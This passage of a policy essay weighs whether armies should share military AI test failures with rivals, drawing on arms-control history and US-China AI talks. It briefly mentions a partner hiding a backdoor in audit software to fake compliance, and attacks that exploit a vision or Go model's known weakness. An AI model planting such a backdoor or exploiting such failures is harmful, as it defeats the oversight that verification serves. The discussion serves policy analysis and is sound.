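Another approach is to share remedies without disclosing the failures behind them. In August 2026, more than 120 technology organisations in NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE, an exchange for confidential reports of AI failures and near misses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, SAFE could publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings drawn from those reports. The Linux Foundation said the industry had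 no broadly adopted framework for sharing such failures confidentially.

Blackwell's theorem also applies to remedies, because the people who write them work from the findings. A rule that flags every object identified as a truck near trees at sunrise reveals the tree-line finding. Having a person check any vehicle on which two sensors disagree reveals much less, and a rival could adopt that rule for its own drones without knowing which failure prompted it.

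The theorem compares a blurred report with a full one. If an army refuses to share the full report, its rival would otherwise have nothing, so even a vague warning helps the rival. The theorem also assumes that the reader has time to use everything in the report. A busy officer might read a one-page summary and ignore 400 pages of test logs, so the summary could be more useful to that officer.

### What secrecy cost the Pentagon's own programmes

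Withholding detail can also leave an army's own engineers uninformed. GAO found that the Pentagon typically classified vulnerabilities in fielded weapons as Top Secret or higher, which made it hard for people working on different weapons to learn from each other. Officials who assessed the vulnerabilities of many weapons were not allowed to share what they learned about specific ones with other programmes. Experts told GAO that designers could repeat a flaw in a new weapon because they didn't know it had caused trouble in an old one.

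Officials responsible for one heavily connected weapon said it was only as secure as its weakest link, but they couldn't get information about the weaknesses of the systems linked to it. Some operators weren't cleared to read about the threats they were supposed to defend against. Some Navy ships had nowhere to receive or store highly classified material.

GAO accepted that sharing was dangerous, because a potential adversary that understands a weapon well has more ways to attack it. It said the Pentagon had so far chosen to protect the information rather than share it, perhaps because the stakes were so high. GAO (2021) later reported that the Pentagon was running more cyber tests of its weapons, which will have given it more findings to protect or share.

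The Pentagon can solve part of this problem by clearing more of its own designers to read the full finding. But a programme that has a vague summary for foreigners may be tempted to send it to its own engineers too, because it is easier to distribute. The engineers would then lack the same details as a rival, although the army has much less reason to hide those details from them.

### Proving a score without showing the test

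A rival has good reason to doubt any failure rate an army publishes about itself. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, offer a partial solution. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues described how a developer could use them to prove a machine-learning model's test score without releasing its parameters.

For the recognition model, the army would first publish a commitment to the parameters, which is a short string of characters. Nobody can read the parameters from the string, and if the army changed them, they would no longer match it. The army would do the same for the test images and their correct labels. It would then run the model and generate a proof that the committed model missed 6.15% of the vehicles in the committed images. The rival can check the proof without seeing the model or the images.

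A proof is zero-knowledge if someone who knew only that the statement was true could have convincingly imitated everything the checker sees. The proof makes the overall rate more believable but reveals nothing else, so the rival can't extract the 60% under concealment from it. For the same reason, the rival's engineers can't learn which conditions are hazardous, why the model fails in them, or what to check on their own drones.

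Bucknall and colleagues class audits whose results others can check as verification, which mostly confirms existing claims, whereas evaluation uncovers new information about a system. They warn that a partner who helps build the checking software might hide a backdoor in it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the software in the open and paying people who find flaws.

A cryptographic proof of a test score can't show that the test was fair. An army could commit to 2,000 easy images of vehicles in sunlight and prove an excellent score, or prove a score for a model that it never installs in its drones. Inspectors could compare the software on a drone with the commitment, but that would give them physical access to the drone, which the army might object to more than sharing the score.

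The rival could supply the test images to make sure they are hard enough. But if it can ask for a proven score on any images it likes, it can submit only images of concealed vehicles and learn that the model misses 60% of them. The two sides would need to limit the rival to one large, mixed set of images, or have a trusted third party choose them. The rival would then have a reliable overall failure rate, but its engineers would still have to find the dangerous conditions themselves.

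## How rival states have handled weapons test data

There is no public record of two rival states exchanging findings about how their military AI fails. But rivals have bargained for decades over data about missiles, warships and nuclear weapons. Usually one side wanted evidence about a weapon, and the other feared the evidence would also help an attacker.

### A model of inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this trade-off between transparency and security mathematically. In the model, one state could secretly build a new weapon, and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. They can agree that the first state will hold back in return for concessions, which saves both the cost of an arms race or a war. The deal may include inspections.

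Any deal with inspections must meet two conditions. The inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected state does better by complying. But they must not learn so much about its forces that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or out-arming it than by keeping the deal.

Without the discount that the model applies to future gains, the condition for catching cheats is

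$$\big(\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)\big)\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k$$

$\lambda$ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given year, and $k$ is the programme's cost. $G$ is what the cheater would gain from the finished weapon, compared with its position after the deal collapses. $\tau$ is the chance that inspectors detect a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. $S$ is the extra value that the deal creates, which the cheater stands to lose. In the model, nobody can hide a finished weapon, so the bracket is the total chance that the cheating is discovered.

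In an invented example, the programme has a 10% chance of success and costs 0.5 units, the weapon is worth 40 units, and the deal's surplus is 10 units. The inspectors then need at least a 28% chance of detecting the programme each year. If the weapon were worth 60 units, they would need at least a 50% chance.

The other condition sets an upper limit on access. Suppose the inspecting state would be tempted to attack once its inspectors had enough access for a 40% chance of detection. Any level of access that gave a chance between 28% and 40% would then support a deal. If the temptation began at 20%, no level would work, because a deal needs at least 28%.

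In the model, if inspections carried no military risk, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon was, because the inspected state could just admit more inspectors. Explaining why arms control is rare therefore requires both distrust and fear of what the inspectors will learn.

### Britain's bare cupboard

Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would reveal its shortages of war material, a concern similar to an army's reluctance to disclose test failures. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. The following year the First Lord of the Admiralty called the problem the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials worried about France as well as possible enemies. Britain had guaranteed France's security against a German attack, and if French inspectors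 saw the stocks, they might conclude that the guarantee was worthless.

Britain helped block inspections of land and air forces, and the great powers did not agree to limit either. They did limit large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties, which needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build and spies and reporters could see it under construction.

In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman describe a 1964 proposal to freeze the numbers of American and Soviet missiles. American officials noted that inspections might expose their warheads and penetration aids, the devices that help a warhead get past defences. They decided that factory inspections were against American interests, but that they couldn't check Soviet compliance without them. A similar agreement became possible in 1972 because satellites could by then count missile silos.

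Rival states agreed to inspections when checking compliance exposed few military secrets, or when negotiators found ways to expose fewer. In talks on intermediate-range missiles that began in 1980, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In a later round, they proposed intrusive inspections at only one factory and devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles. Soviet political leaders meanwhile decided that their generals' resistance was more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military power. The two sides signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

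These cases fit the model well, but that is partly a matter of judgement, because Coe and Vaynman infer how severe the trade-off was from what officials said and wrote. Officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons may cite secrecy because it is a convenient argument. The Soviet leaders' change of mind also suggests that a government can misjudge how dangerous its own disclosures would be.

### When the weakness is what gets disclosed

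In the INF case, negotiators needed to know one fact about each missile, and that fact was separate from the military secrets, so a well-designed sensor could measure it without revealing them. The tree-line finding can't be divided this way, because the rival's engineers and tank crews would use the same details.

Disclosing a weakness also lacks the main benefit of inspections in the model, which is a higher chance of catching a cheat. The tree-line finding would improve the rival's prospects in a war but would not reveal whether the army was keeping any promise. Any benefit would have to come from elsewhere, such as fewer accidents.

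An army that has disclosed a weakness cannot take the disclosure back and can only repair the weakness. By contrast, a state that loses confidence in an arms control deal can expel the inspectors, which in Coe and Vaynman's model restores its earlier military position.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could hold sensitive information and tell the other side only whether the inspected state was complying. A third party could also hold records of AI failures, but their Iraqi case shows the risks. UN inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq in the 1990s needed access to the office that guarded Saddam Hussein because it was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. The CIA reportedly penetrated the inspection teams and used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and Washington took this as evidence that he had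 weapons to hide. Rivals could similarly misread a state's refusal to share records of AI failures.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 weapon technologies to see where such problems are worst. They asked how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is widespread, they will see more secrets unrelated to the deal. States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology that was both hard to distinguish and widespread, including drones and cyber weapons. A learned vision model probably has both properties, since the same software can label tanks or delivery vans and an army may use it in many systems.

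### Missile flight data under START

The closest precedent for exchanging test records is the exchange of telemetry, the measurements that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. Engineers use it to find out whether the engines and guidance worked, and if not, why.

Under the START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, each side had to broadcast telemetry from its long-range missile tests unencrypted, with limited exceptions. It also had to give the other side recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The treaty limited the number of warheads and the total weight that missiles could deliver, and telemetry helped each side check both limits.

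The weight calculation is simple in principle. Suppose an engine pushes with a force of 200,000 newtons and the missile's accelerometer reads 50 metres per second squared just before the fuel runs out. Dividing the force by the acceleration gives a mass of 4 tonnes. If the empty stage weighs 1.5 tonnes, the missile is carrying 2.5 tonnes of warheads and equipment.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, reduced the exchange of telemetry to at most five launches a year by each side, in equal numbers. Each country chose which of its own launches to share. American officials argued that they needed less telemetry because the new treaty didn't limit the weight a missile could deliver and because inspectors would check the warheads on deployed missiles. Republican senators objected that the United States would learn less about the new missiles Russia was developing.

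Russia had resisted sharing more partly because it feared that the data would help American missile defence. Knowing how long a missile's engines burn and when it releases its warheads would help engineers design an interceptor. In December 2009 Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, said that Russia should receive data on American missile defences in return for data on its offensive weapons. Russia was also testing new missiles, while the United States mostly flew types that had been in service for years, so exchanging equal numbers of recordings would have taught the Americans more than the Russians.

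New START let each side choose which launches to share telemetry from. This compromise made the exchange acceptable by limiting what it revealed. A state could leave out launches that went wrong, so each side learned little about the other's failures. Even with telemetry, a specialist has to work out from the measurements which weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

This reduced exchange ended in 2023. Russia suspended its participation in New START that February, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the United States stopped supplying telemetry in June. Russia said it would continue to announce missile launches in advance under a separate 1988 agreement. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met that November and agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

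### The SM-3's burnout speed

From 2011 to 2013, U.S. policymakers debated whether to give Russia a single number about the SM-3, an interceptor launched from ships or land that destroys missiles in space by colliding with them. The Obama administration planned to base SM-3s in Europe to defend against Iranian missiles, and Russia feared that later versions could also intercept Russian missiles.

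The number was the SM-3's burnout speed, which is how fast it is travelling when its fuel runs out, and which largely determines how far it can reach. If an interceptor has 300 seconds to meet its target, it can cover about 900 kilometres at 3 kilometres a second and about 1,350 kilometres at 4.5, ignoring gravity and the time it takes to accelerate. With the true figure, Russian engineers could have checked the American claim that the SM-3 was too slow to threaten their long-range missiles, and calculated which areas it couldn't defend. American critics also worried that Russia might pass the figure to Iran.

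Reports in late 2011 that the administration might share the figure caused an uproar in Congress. Senator Mark Kirk held up the confirmation of Michael McFaul, Obama's nominee for ambassador to Moscow, until he received assurances about missile-defence secrets. Congress then required the president to give it 60 days' notice before sharing classified missile-defence information with Russia. Obama signed the law but said he would not let the requirement interfere with his authority over foreign affairs. In March 2012 a Pentagon official told Congress that the administration was still considering sharing some classified data.

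The administration also invited Russia to watch an SM-3 test and measure it with Russian sensors. Unlike handing over the figure, this would not have required Russia to trust an American number, and it would have revealed only what Russia might have been able to observe anyway. Russia did not take up the offer, and it was more concerned about later versions of the missile that did not yet exist.

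In March 2013 the Pentagon cancelled the interceptor version that worried Russia most. The following month Obama wrote to Putin and, according to Russian press reports, proposed a legally binding agreement on exchanging information. The two governments never concluded one, and Congress later barred the Pentagon from spending money to give Russia burnout speeds or telemetry from interceptor tests.

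Independent analysts had already published speed estimates of about 3 kilometres a second for the early SM-3 and about 4.5 for a planned version. The official figure would mainly have added precision, so Congress may have been protecting less than it thought. But if Congress wouldn't let an administration disclose the interceptor's speed for reassurance, it would be even less likely to accept the disclosure of a fault, such as a condition in which the interceptor misses.

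### The decision to classify decoys

In 2002 the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency announced that it would classify details of the targets and decoys in future tests of a different interceptor, the ground-based system that defends the United States against long-range missiles. In these tests, a rocket releases a mock warhead and some decoys in space, and the interceptor has to find and hit the warhead. The agency argued that an adversary could use the details to learn which countermeasures the system had trouble with.

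Critics, including Democrats in Congress and Philip Coyle, who had run the Pentagon's operational test office until 2001, suspected that the secrecy was meant mainly to keep the public from seeing how easy the tests were. They argued that the decoys were so simple that an enemy could learn little from them. In earlier tests the decoys had been balloons that looked quite unlike the mock warhead to the interceptor's sensor, and the interceptor had been programmed in advance with what to look for. It had hit the target in four of six attempts, but if the tests were easy, that rate was much weaker evidence that the system worked.

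The U.S. Missile Defense Agency may have classified the appearance of its test decoys both for military reasons and to avoid embarrassment. The secrecy makes military sense because an opponent could use those details to decide what to imitate or avoid. Whether each test hit or missed remained public. The agency acknowledged that in December 2002 the part of the interceptor that strikes the target failed to separate from its booster, and that in two later tests the interceptor never left its silo. An enemy can't make an American interceptor stay in its silo, so disclosing these failures revealed very little that an attacker could use.

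The agency disclosed failures that an opponent couldn't cause and hid the conditions that an opponent could reproduce. An army could apply the same rule to its AI systems. But the people deciding which details are dangerous also have an interest in looking successful, so someone with a security clearance and no stake in the programme should check their decisions.

### Why simple nuclear locks could be shared

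In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied what determined whether the United States helped other nuclear powers keep their weapons safe. One of his main examples is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code.

In the early 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union about the locks on American nuclear warheads, hoping it would install its own. The early locks were fairly simple, and the idea was the valuable part. Once Soviet engineers understood a lock's purpose, they could design one for a Soviet warhead without seeing an American warhead or showing anyone their own.

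Later locks were much harder to share. Designers built them deep into the weapon so that a thief couldn't bypass them, and nobody can explain such a lock fully without explaining parts of the warhead. Engineers also learn much of the necessary knowledge through experience and can't simply write it down. Passing it on requires specialists from both countries to work together for a long time, which gives each side more chances to learn the other's secrets. The United States did not share this technology with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001, although it helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites. Pakistani officials, for their part, feared that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

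Ding's explanation applies fairly well to AI safety measures. A state can tell a rival in one sentence to keep its test images separate from its training images, but helping the rival build a monitor that detects when its model is unreliable could require the rival's engineers to reveal how the model works and the helping state to reveal how it gained its expertise.

The argument for sharing simple locks applies much less well to failure findings. A simple lock was safe to share because the idea revealed nothing about any particular American weapon. The tree-line finding is just as simple, but it is entirely about one system. Its simplicity makes it easier for an opponent to use, just as people learned to beat Go programs from a simple description of the ring attack.

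### How the promised benefits have worked out

The strongest reason to share test failures with a rival is that the rival's accident could kill people on both sides or start a war. If two armies' patrol drones both mistake fishing boats for warships in heavy swell, an army that has found the fault in testing could warn the other and prevent a disaster. Sharing would help most where the two sides' forces operate close together.

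Past safety cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union offers some support for sharing test findings with a rival, but it is better evidence for sharing rules and ideas. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, American and Soviet naval officers met every year to discuss dangerous encounters, which by most accounts became less common. The officers discussed how captains had behaved, not the technical weaknesses of their ships. The Soviet Union also adopted locks on its nuclear weapons after the United States explained the idea, but nobody can count the accidents the locks prevented or say how much the explanation contributed.

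Advance information could also stop a state from mistaking an accident for an attack. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a scientific rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow to share data on missile launches, but it never opened.

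In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Two days later India publicly said the launch was an accident, which it first blamed on a technical malfunction. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own inquiry and later dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Pakistan didn't retaliate, although it had no record of how the missile could fail.

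The Norwegian and Indian cases suggest that a quick, believable message to the right people matters more in a crisis than knowledge of a weapon's faults. This could be somewhat less true of AI weapons, because knowing a patrol drone's error rate would help a rival judge whether an attack was an accident.

Disclosing a weakness might also be credible evidence that a state tests carefully. Rivals have some reason to believe an admission that can harm the state making it. But an army could admit only to faults it has already repaired, or invent one in the hope that the rival will rely on it in battle. The INF sensor and the offer to let Russia measure an SM-3 were more convincing because the other side could check for itself. A rival can't check a failure finding unless it can run the tested system.

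The last benefit is reciprocity, in which each disclosure brings one in return. This worked for START telemetry for about 15 years. However, it depends on both sides giving up things of similar value, and Russia's complaint shows how hard that is to arrange. If an army with three vision models and a rival with thirty each disclose a weakness in one model, the army has exposed a third of its models and the rival a thirtieth. Neither side can be sure that the other has disclosed its worst fault. Rivals can count missile tests from outside because the tests are large and visible, which made it easier to notice a missing recording. Most tests of AI software take place indoors on computers, so a rival can't count them.

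### The American and Chinese dialogue on AI

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began in Switzerland in 2024 and went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the U.S. national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. They would presumably be just as suspicious of an American request for Chinese failure data.

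The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that years of these quiet discussions had made the agreement possible. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, said in the same report that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. Unofficial meetings may therefore be the easiest place to discuss testing, though participants with security clearances still can't discuss classified findings there.

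In September 2026, official contacts resumed with a narrower aim. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (LB.ua, *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, the White House announced that they had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

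Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover incidents such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought the channel could remain useful when tensions rose, but that its survival would depend on how both sides protected sensitive information.

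On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Horowitz and Scharre suggested a similar exchange of test procedures in 2021, but Bessent was talking about advanced models in general rather than weapons.

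Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In the more general Chinese account, reported in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" but, KJZZ reported, did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

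None of these public accounts includes test failures of military systems, and the best practices Bessent mentioned are methods rather than results. The two governments could share some information about failures through the incident channel, but only after a failure had caused harm or threatened to. Neither would have reason to notify the other that its drone had mislabeled tanks on a test range, but it might do so if the drone strayed across a border and fired. Even then, it could say that the drone had malfunctioned without saying why. A fuller explanation would be more convincing, but it would also show the other side how to make the drone malfunction again. Unless the two governments agree in advance how much a notice should explain, officials will have to decide during a crisis.

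American and Chinese officials could prepare for an AI error that might start or escalate a war, and they could do so without exchanging any real findings. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how such an error could happen, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". The officials could write these scenarios together about invented drones and practise the messages they would send.
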